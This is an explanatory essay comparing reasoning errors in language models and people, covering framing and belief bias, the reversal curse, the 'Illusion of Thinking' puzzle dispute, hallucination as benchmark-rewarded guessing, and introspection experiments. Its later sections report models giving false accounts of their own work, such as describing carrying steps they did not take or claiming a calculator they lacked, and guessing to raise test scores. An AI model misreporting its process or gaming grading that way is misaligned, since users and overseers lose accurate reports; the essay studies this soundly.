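| GPT-4o | 100 | 59 | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 70 | 27 | 7 |

The models' gaps without cards are comparable in size to the 50-point gap in the original experiment. Most of the cards argued against the gamble, which favoured the safe option under either wording, so the smaller gaps with cards don't necessarily mean that extra reading made the models more rational.

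In the same study, 198 students chose the safe option 19 percentage points more often when it was worded as a gain, in cases where they had opened at most one card. The students saw two of the topics only as gains and the other two only as losses, so differences between the topics may explain part of the gap.

Training for reasoning seems to remove this error too. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which the wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models.

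### Whether models copy human errors or make their own

A model might make a human error because people make that error in its training text. It might also solve the problem in a way that leads to the same error.

There is some evidence that models copy the framing effect from known problems. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on an original framing problem and on an edited version. In the original, loss wording raised the probability Jev gave to the gamble by 34 points, as it would with people. In the edited version, loss wording lowered it by 11 points. A general dislike of losses would have shifted the probability in the same direction in both versions, so Jev had probably learned something about the original problem. The six models in the table showed the human pattern on problems with new subject matter, but those problems still had 600 units and a safe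 option that kept a third of them, so a model could have recognised the famous problem.

Models could develop belief bias without copying people's mistakes. In most of what people write, the sentence after "therefore" is true. A network that learns to predict text will learn to expect a believable sentence there, even if every argument in its training data is valid. People may rely on plausibility for a similar reason, since true conclusions usually come with reasonable arguments. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) summarises work by Kim and colleagues that fits this account. They found that models learn methods of inference that don't depend on the subject, but these are entangled with knowledge of the world.

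Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, looked for the cause inside the models. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday problems. In one, coffee is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. About 79 per cent of people correctly chose "colder", but fewer than 1 per cent did when the coffee was replaced with stew. People may assume that a story with stew and a stove is about heating the stew, so not all of these answers are failures of reasoning. But people often repeated their mistakes when they saw a problem again, so they weren't just guessing.

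Google's Gemma 4 12B, the model most like people, did worse on the same kinds of problem as they did. Its results had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy across 22 combinations of topic and question format. The researchers then tested its attention heads, the separate attention operations in each layer, by replacing a head's activity with what it had produced for a slightly different problem and measuring the effect on the answer. Some heads had a larger effect when the problems differed in an irrelevant detail, such as a mountain in place of a painting, and others when the difference affected the answer, such as "south" in place of "north".

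Switching off the heads that responded to irrelevant content made the model much less like people. Switching off the other group had less effect than switching off heads at random. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the model resembles people because it matches patterns, and that people probably match patterns too. The experiment is good evidence about the model. However, switching off the content-sensitive heads also reduced its accuracy, so some of the lost likeness may be due to general damage. The conclusion about people is less secure because it rests on their answers alone.

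People answered 71 per cent of these problems correctly, compared with 90 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 87 per cent for GPT-5.2. The two stronger models matched people less well because they avoided common human mistakes.

Song, Han and Goodman's 2026 survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, lists three sources of human-like bias in models: the text they learn from, the design of the transformer, and training on the preferences of human raters, who are biased themselves. Because of its design, a transformer usually reads each token without access to later ones, which can give early information too much influence. A person may make the same error for a different reason, because they have stopped listening. Song and colleagues classify these biases as fundamental failures rooted in how developers design and train models. However, belief bias and framing effects have nearly disappeared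 from the strongest models, which is a reason to doubt that these failures are fundamental.

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show which source caused an error. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), people who read such reasoning agreed on whether the answer was wrong but not on why.

### Rare answers, reversed facts and letters

Some errors of language models look strange because few people would make them. They suggest that the model uses a different procedure.

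*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 on decoding messages with every letter shifted 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51 per cent of the time when the hidden sentence was likely and 13 per cent when it was unlikely, although the decoding steps are identical. A model trained to predict text combines the evidence in the code with how common each possible answer is. If the code favours a rare word over a common one by five to one, but the common word is used 20 times as often, the common word comes out four times as likely. People do something similar when they read bad handwriting, and it usually helps them. But someone decoding a message letter by letter would not normally replace it with a more familiar sentence.

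McCoy's group later found that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did much better than earlier models but was still more accurate when the answer was likely. Writing out its steps helps because the model can decode one letter at a time, and no single letter is very unlikely.

A second unusual error is the failure to reverse a fact. Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's mother or father 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33 per cent of the time. Text about the actor Tom Cruise and his mother, for example, usually starts with him. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes her name more probable after his, but does little to make his name more probable after hers. When the sentence is in the context, a model can usually answer in either direction, because attention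 lets it look up the name it needs.

People can also have trouble recalling things in reverse, such as the alphabet, but they rarely have trouble reversing a simple fact about who is whose mother. The cause of models' reversal errors remains in any model that learns from left to right, but developers can reduce its effects by training on text that states facts in both orders, and an agent can search for the parent's name.

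Letter counting became a popular test after several chatbots said that "strawberry" contains two r's instead of three. A model receives the word as one or a few tokens rather than as letters, so it can count the r's reliably only if it has learned the spelling from other text. Someone who had only heard the word would be in a similar position. Readers who can see every letter make a related mistake. When told to cross out each t on a page, they miss many of those in "the", apparently because they take in very common words whole.

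To avoid miscounting letters, a reasoning model can simply write the word out with its letters separated and then count them, and an agent can count them with one line of code. The weakness remains when a model answers at once about an unfamiliar word, but it is evidence of how the model receives text and tells us very little about how it reasons. The Stroop and n-back errors of earlier models are better evidence about reasoning, because those models had the information they needed and failed to use it.

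### Drawing conclusions and choosing evidence

People and models can also get similar scores while making different kinds of mistake. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a game that separates two kinds. One of four buttons shows red nine times in ten, and the other three show red half the time. A player presses buttons 2 to 15 times, with some buttons blocked on each turn, and then must name the button that shows red most often.

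Each button starts with a probability of 25 per cent. If button A shows red, the probability that it is the special one becomes

0.25 × 0.9 / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.375

A green result would instead reduce it to about 6 per cent. The best strategy is always to press the most probable button available and to name the most probable one at the end. This strategy wins 67.8 per cent of games.

The people won about 61 per cent of their games, roughly the same as the best language model, GPT-5 mini. The researchers calculated how many games each player lost by drawing the wrong conclusion from its evidence, and how many by collecting poor evidence. Several reasoning models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model chose its evidence less well. Allowing longer reasoning reduced losses from wrong conclusions by 10.9 points on average and losses from poor evidence by only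 3.0, although in one model the researchers checked, choosing a button used more tokens than naming the winner.

This is a real difference between people and the models tested, and measuring only accuracy would have hidden it. It fits how models learn, since most of their training text already contains the evidence the writer thought relevant. But the study used only one game, and choosing evidence well in a game with four buttons may not carry over to ordinary research.

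### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published the best-known argument from errors. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
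- In checker jumping, red and blue pieces in a row have to change places by sliding or jumping forwards.
- In river crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
- In blocks world, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

Solving the Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, which is 31 for five, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked each move.

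Shojaee and colleagues tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles of varying difficulty. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as their reasoning versions. Reasoning helped on harder ones, but once the puzzles passed a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point the models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle hardly helped. The researchers wrote that models might face fundamental barriers to reasoning that generalises.

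*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, made two main objections. The stronger was that the river-crossing puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the researchers had counted each failure to solve it as a model's error. The other was that the models ran out of room or cut their answers short. One wrote that it would leave out the rest of a Hanoi solution to avoid making it too long. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 discs, several models nearly always succeeded, though there were only a few trials.

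The length limit explains fewer of the failures than it first appeared to. By Lawsen's corrected estimate, a model with 64,000 tokens has room to write out solutions for 12 or 13 discs, but most models failed before nine. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the largest Hanoi puzzles, concentrated on river crossings with fewer than six pairs, and answered their critics. They said that with eight discs, models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 of 255, long before they ran out of space. Models also mostly failed river crossings with three or more pairs, although the three-pair puzzle needs only 11 moves.

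Random slips at a steady rate cannot explain the results either. At a rate that made half of all attempts go wrong by move 40, only about 58 per cent should get through the 31 moves of a five-disc puzzle without a mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five-disc puzzles almost every time, so something about the larger puzzles made each move harder.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated the two disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few Hanoi moves at a time, giving the model the current position each time, and it still began to fail at around eight discs. But it reliably solved river crossings with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle is long but easy, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very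 few sequences work, so length alone was not the problem. *BeyondBench* (2025) suggests another cause, reporting that reasoning models begin a seven-disc tower correctly and carry out many steps before they lose track of the position. That can't be the only cause either, because Gemini failed at Hanoi even when it was given the position.

Writing a program and carrying it out by hand are different abilities. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks, so a model may have recalled one. Shojaee and colleagues therefore argue that allowing tools would reveal nothing about reasoning. But people who know how to do long division also make slips on a 30-digit number, and we don't take those slips as evidence that they don't understand division.

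None of these studies reports how people do on the same puzzles. A person with real discs can see where they are, while a model writing a list has to work out the positions from its own text. In a fair test, people would write all 255 moves for eight discs without touching or drawing anything. Many would probably lose track, get bored or cut the list short. If they failed at about the same size and in the same places, the collapse would be an error that people and models share. It would be a difference if people, once they had the method, worked through it slowly but reliably. The experiments show that models of early 2025 were poor at carrying out long procedures in writing, but not whether people are better.

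### When the answer key is wrong

We also need to know the right answers to count errors. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and the answers were numbers or sequences that a model could not easily guess. In October 2026 they reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in an agent harness with web search and programming tools, got 49 right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46.

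The researchers first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they checked with the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these, all of those answers turned out to be right. Astra's one error was on a problem that asked for an equation producing a given curve. The problem involved some play on the wording, and no other model solved it either.

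*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined 98 questions from an expert-written physics test on which graders had rejected a model's answers. It traced 86 of the rejections to faults in the test, 4 to the grading and 8 to the model. Removing the faulty questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47 to 79 per cent. Critics who used the lower score to judge the model's reasoning would have blamed it mostly for human mistakes. A faulty answer key also distorts error consistency, because it marks a correct model as wrong and an expert who shares the key's mistake as right.

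Some of the weaker models' errors in TheoPhysEval resemble common human ones. One problem adapted a published calculation from five dimensions to four. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM 5.3 found the paper and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, much as a student copies a worked example without noticing that the question is different. Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake when it took starting values from a paper instead of from the question.

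Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, but an agent can reach a correct number through an argument with gaps. *PHYRD* (2026), which examines whole derivations in theoretical physics, found that models complete many individual steps, but calculation errors and missing arguments prevent complete solutions. Giving models tools greatly reduced calculation errors but left conceptual errors about as common. Chandra and colleagues also report from experience that agents are poor at changing course when a problem proves too hard, and at choosing problems that physicists find interesting. They did not measure either ability, and a test with a fixed question and a known answer could not measure them.

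## Invented facts and invented explanations: hallucination, confabulation and guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), researchers mostly at OpenAI asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different title and year, all of them wrong. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Critics often treat hallucinations as errors that no reasoning mind would make.

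In people, a hallucination is an experience, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. Nothing in the dissertation titles suggests that the chatbots perceived anything, and Kalai and colleagues say that human and language-model hallucinations differ fundamentally. A confabulation is a false account that a person gives sincerely to fill a gap in memory or self-knowledge. A guess can fill the same gap with the same words, but a person who guesses has some sense that the answer may be wrong.

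### Alexander's exam comparison

Scott Alexander argues in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that models guess. At school, he guessed on multiple-choice tests and probably gained a few marks. Guessing can gain marks on other questions too. "Thomas Edison" might be right for one in ten questions about who invented something, and "John Smith" for one in 10,000 questions about a person, so a pupil who cared only about marks would never leave a blank. Most pupils do leave blanks, because it would be humiliating to write an essay claiming that Edison invented the cotton gin in 1910.

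Alexander writes that models have no shame and always guess in training, because right guesses are rewarded and wrong ones are not punished. They keep guessing in ordinary use. Their declining to answer is therefore the behavior that needs explaining, and Alexander attributes it to later training. If this is right, a hallucination is not evidence of blind pattern-matching, because students guess for the same reason.

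Training does penalise base models for wrong guesses, contrary to the claim that such guesses carry no penalty. As a reader of Astral Codex Ten objected, the less probability the model gave to the token that came next, the larger the penalty. A model with no information about a man's birthday does best by giving each date a probability of about one in 365. If it put 90 per cent on one date, it would usually receive a large penalty.

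The probabilities can therefore reflect the model's lack of information quite accurately. But the sampling software has to pick one date, and "He was born on 3 July" doesn't show that the other 364 dates were also possible outputs. "I don't know" is a rare output because biographies rarely include it. A base model can thus produce a confident falsehood even when its probabilities are not overconfident.

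### The Kalai analysis of training and grading

Kalai and colleagues explain why a base model would make errors even if its training text contained none. Spelling mostly follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model can learn a birthday only from a text that states it.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses a method devised by Alan Turing to estimate how many facts such as birthdays a model will lack. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook, the chance that the next bird will be of a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

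The proof compares writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true, when half the statements are true and half are random errors. Leaving out some small corrections,

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

A model that knows nothing about birthdays does no better at judging them than a coin toss, which is wrong 50 per cent of the time. Doubling that gives 100 per cent, which is about how often a model that made up dates would be wrong.

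This result applies to models whose probabilities are roughly accurate, as those of base models tend to be. It does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate.

Developers can train a model to decline, but the usual tests discourage it. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and the model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns on average

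p − (1 − p)c

If a correct answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores zero, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average. "I don't know" scores zero, so the model does better by guessing. If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and the model should decline to answer. Declining is the better choice whenever the penalty is more than a ninth of a point.

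Guessing can change how models rank on a test. Suppose two models each know 60 of 100 answers. One declines the other 40 questions and scores 60. The other guesses, gets four right, and scores 64. If the test deducted a point for each error, the guesser would score 28. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error, so that answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 90 per cent, the deduction is nine points per error.

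The arithmetic shows what the tests reward, but not how many of the hallucinations users see result from those rewards. OpenAI gave an example when it announced the paper in September 2025. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24 per cent of the questions correctly and 75 per cent incorrectly, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent incorrectly, and declined to answer 52 per cent. Ranking the models by correct answers would put the older one first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

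Such figures depend heavily on the questions, so no single number describes how often a model hallucinates. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, had Meta's LLaMA-3-8B complete factual statements about people and other subjects. It was wrong about 95 per cent of the time on subjects whose Wikipedia pages had few readers, and 48 per cent on the most popular ones. A larger model with web search would do far better than this small one from 2024, but it would probably still do worse on obscure subjects than on famous ones.

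### Recognised names and refusals

Lindsey and colleagues traced one mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that determines whether it answers a question or declines. When they presented the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, the model completed it with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model replied with an apology and a statement that it had no definite record of such a person.

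In a chat, features that promote a "can't answer" response are apparently active by default. Features for well-known people and topics suppress them, so when asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball" instead of refusing. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

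This mechanism can go wrong without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Some of the features for known people were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined without this intervention. The mechanism seems to respond to whether the name is familiar, which is an imperfect guide to whether the model has the answer.

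People may also judge what they have memorised by how familiar it feels, without access to the memory itself, according to research mentioned in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026). A quiz contestant who has heard of a composer may press the buzzer and then be unable to recall a title. The contestant can still admit this, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, once it had begun to answer, supplied a plausible title.

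The account of the mechanism is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and many interventions had an effect only when they were much stronger than the model's natural activity.

### Whether models register their own inventions

Alexander goes further and claims that a model shows internal activity related to deception while hallucinating, and so fails a kind of lie detector test. The essay was originally titled "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends persuaded Alexander to drop that title because a model that answers "John Smith" has no better answer to conceal. Alexander still believes that the model knows its guess is unlikely to be right.

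Cheang and colleagues provide a good test of this by separating two kinds of false answer. LLaMA-3-8B might say that an obscure woman was born in Portland when it has learned nothing about her. It might also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because it has often read the two names together. The researchers sorted the errors by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the answer. If the prediction changed a great deal, the answer had depended on something the model had learned about that person. About 16 per cent of the errors depended on learned information in this way.

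Detectors that examine the model's internal activity distinguished pure inventions from correct answers with scores of 0.86 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. For errors based on learned associations, they scored only 0.48 to 0.69. After refusal training, the model declined 82 per cent of the questions it had answered with pure inventions, but only 33 per cent of those it had answered wrongly from a learned association. The researchers conclude that the model's internal activity reflects whether it is recalling something, but not whether what it recalls is true.

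Alexander's claim is therefore partly right. When a small model makes something up from nothing, its internal activity is distinctive. When it relies on a misleading association, its activity shows no known sign that the answer is false. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) also reports that models caught a smaller share of their own false sentences on the kinds of fact they knew less about.

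The comparison with lying is weaker still. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that earlier tests of lie detectors for models often confused lack of knowledge with deception, so a detector trained on such tests may respond to ignorance. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) adds that a detector can be nearly perfect on the kind of material it was trained on and worse than chance on other material.

Even a reliable internal difference would not show awareness. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten cited two brain-imaging studies in which true and false memories produced different brain activity, although people endorsed both equally. Likewise, a researcher may be able to detect a model's ignorance from its activity while the model makes no use of that signal. In the CogBattery tests, models' stated confidence poorly reflected the uncertainty in their own probabilities. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals are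 better evidence of awareness, because the signal affects what the model writes.

### Confabulation after brain damage

Korsakoff's syndrome is a severe memory disorder that usually follows a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), often in people who drink heavily. Someone with the syndrome may hold a normal conversation but remember almost nothing of the past few weeks. A patient who has been in hospital for a month may describe a morning at the office when asked about yesterday. The story often contains real memories placed at the wrong time.

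Confabulation can follow other kinds of brain damage too. The neurologist Armin Schnider described a woman in hospital who insisted that she had to go home and feed her baby, who was over 30. She was ready to act on this belief, which someone who was guessing would be unlikely to do. The memory researchers Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch call confabulation "honest lying".

People can also confabulate about why they did something. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient who had had this surgery two pictures at once. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken's claw, and the right half saw a snowy scene. He then pointed to a related picture with each hand, choosing a chicken with his right and a shovel with his left, which the right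 half of the brain controls. The shovel evidently went with the snow, but the speaking half of his brain had not seen any snow. When asked to explain the shovel, he said that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

Gazzaniga concluded that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter", which explains behaviour without having access to its causes. The accurate answer would have been that the patient did not know why he had chosen the shovel, but he did not say so.

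### Healthy people explaining their choices

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that healthy people do something similar. In one experiment they asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the rightmost pair and only 12 per cent the leftmost. No one mentioned the position. When the researchers asked whether it could have mattered, almost everyone said no.

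In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then named examples of various categories. The pair "ocean–moon", for instance, was meant to make them name "Tide" as a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the pairs raised the average share of intended answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Students who said "Tide" explained that it was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

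Nisbett and Wilson also found that observers who only knew about a situation tended to explain behaviour in it much as the participants did. They inferred that people often explain their own behaviour using general ideas about what usually causes it, rather than by observing their own minds. However, the causes in these cases were well hidden. Other psychologists have argued that people can report accurately on what they are attending to, for instance when they talk through a long multiplication as they do it.

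In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported an effect they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they usually gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One man said that he liked earrings, although the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any.

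### A false account of addition

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a similar explanation for its answer to 36 + 59. It had worked out the sum by two parallel routes, not by the carrying method taught in school. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" suggests that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, which mention carrying, while it learned to add through whatever internal procedure produced the right number, which no text described. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which they explain an activity from common knowledge about it rather than by observing it.

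People, too, can report only some of the steps in their own arithmetic. An adult who carries a 1 can usually report doing so, because it is a deliberate step. But few people could say how their brain produces 15 from 6 and 9, and they might well answer "I just know it". The model's error was describing deliberate steps it had not taken. In a worse case, when it had to give the cosine of 23,423, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one.

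### Tests of whether models can detect their internal states

A model that gives a false explanation has failed to report its procedure on that occasion, but it may still be able to report its internal processes on others. Conversation alone cannot establish whether it can, because models are trained on many descriptions of introspection and can imitate them.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore planted internal states with known content in a model. To obtain the pattern for "bread", for instance, Lindsey recorded the model's activity when a user asked about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activity, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing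 the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting any thought and added that the ocean was calm. Lindsey warns that the vivid details in successful reports, such as a thought seeming to arrive from outside, may be confabulated.

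Another of Lindsey's experiments is similar to choice blindness. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if Opus 4.1 had written it. When asked about the word, the model responded that it was an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the "bread" pattern into the model's earlier activity, it responded that the word was intended. The model must have been using that earlier activity to determine whether the word was its own. Most people in the photograph experiment accepted a choice they hadn't made, but their task was harder, because either face was a plausible choice, while "bread" made no sense where it was.

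*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the injection test on open models. The table gives results for Google's Gemma 3 27B. The last row is for a version in which the researchers removed the internal activity that leads it to refuse requests.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Reported an injection when there was one (%) | Reported one when there was none (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40 | 42.3 |
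| Released model | 10.8 | 0 |
| Released model without refusal activity | 63.8 | 7.3 |

The base model's reports were uninformative, because it claimed an injection as often when there was none as when there was one. In another open model, OLMo, the ability to tell the difference first appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The last row suggests that training had also taught Gemma to deny internal states it could detect. Even in that condition, Gemma detected the concept and named it correctly only 24 per cent of the time.

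Singh and colleagues doubt that these results show introspection. A model might only detect that something is unusual, without knowing anything about its internal activity. To test this, they added trials in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without altering its internal activity directly. Four open models often reported an injection there too, even when told to distinguish prompting from injection. The researchers couldn't run the test on the Claude models, so Opus 4.1 might do better.

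They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple programs given only the input text predicted the labels as well as the models did, so the models may not have used any information about that activity.

Some models can detect some changes to their own activity. They do so rarely, but with almost no false alarms. Correctly describing how they added two numbers is a very different ability, and nobody has shown that detecting such changes would improve it.

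### Comparing a model with a patient

Some people compare a language model to a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, and both can fill a gap with fluent, plausible material, but the causes are very different. The patient has lost memories, or the ability to place them in time, through brain damage, whereas the model never learned the fact and answers because its training and grading favoured answering over abstaining. In this respect the model is more like a student who guesses in an exam. Penalising errors would not help the patient, but GPT-5-thinking-mini's results show that a model can make far fewer false statements with no more knowledge than its predecessor.

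Awareness varies more from case to case. A student who writes "Edison" knows that it is a guess, while Schnider's patient was convinced that she had a baby to feed. Researchers can detect an internal sign of ignorance in models for some inventions, but they cannot reliably detect one for many false associations, and nobody has established that the sign amounts to a feeling of doubt. The model's explanation of the sum most resembles confabulation, because the model gave a standard account of a process it apparently could not observe. But healthy shoppers do that too, so the resemblance is no reason to think of the model as damaged.

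A patient with severe amnesia has little to check a false memory against. A model without tools also has little evidence to check its answers against, but a user can ask it the same question several times with no record of its earlier answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, which showed that it was guessing (the true date is in autumn). This check may miss a false association, because the model could output "Chicago" every time. An agent that can search the web can check for either kind of error, but only if it runs a search.

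Patients and models tend to respond to correction in opposite ways. Gilboa and Moscovitch write that patients sometimes cling to a false belief even when confronted with the truth, and those with amnesia may soon forget the correction. A chatbot usually concedes immediately and can read the correction for as long as it remains in the context. Its apology is weak evidence that it has checked anything, because an apology is the most likely reply to "That's wrong" anyway. A better test is to tell the model that a correct answer is wrong. If it withdraws that answer too, it is responding to the objection rather than the facts.
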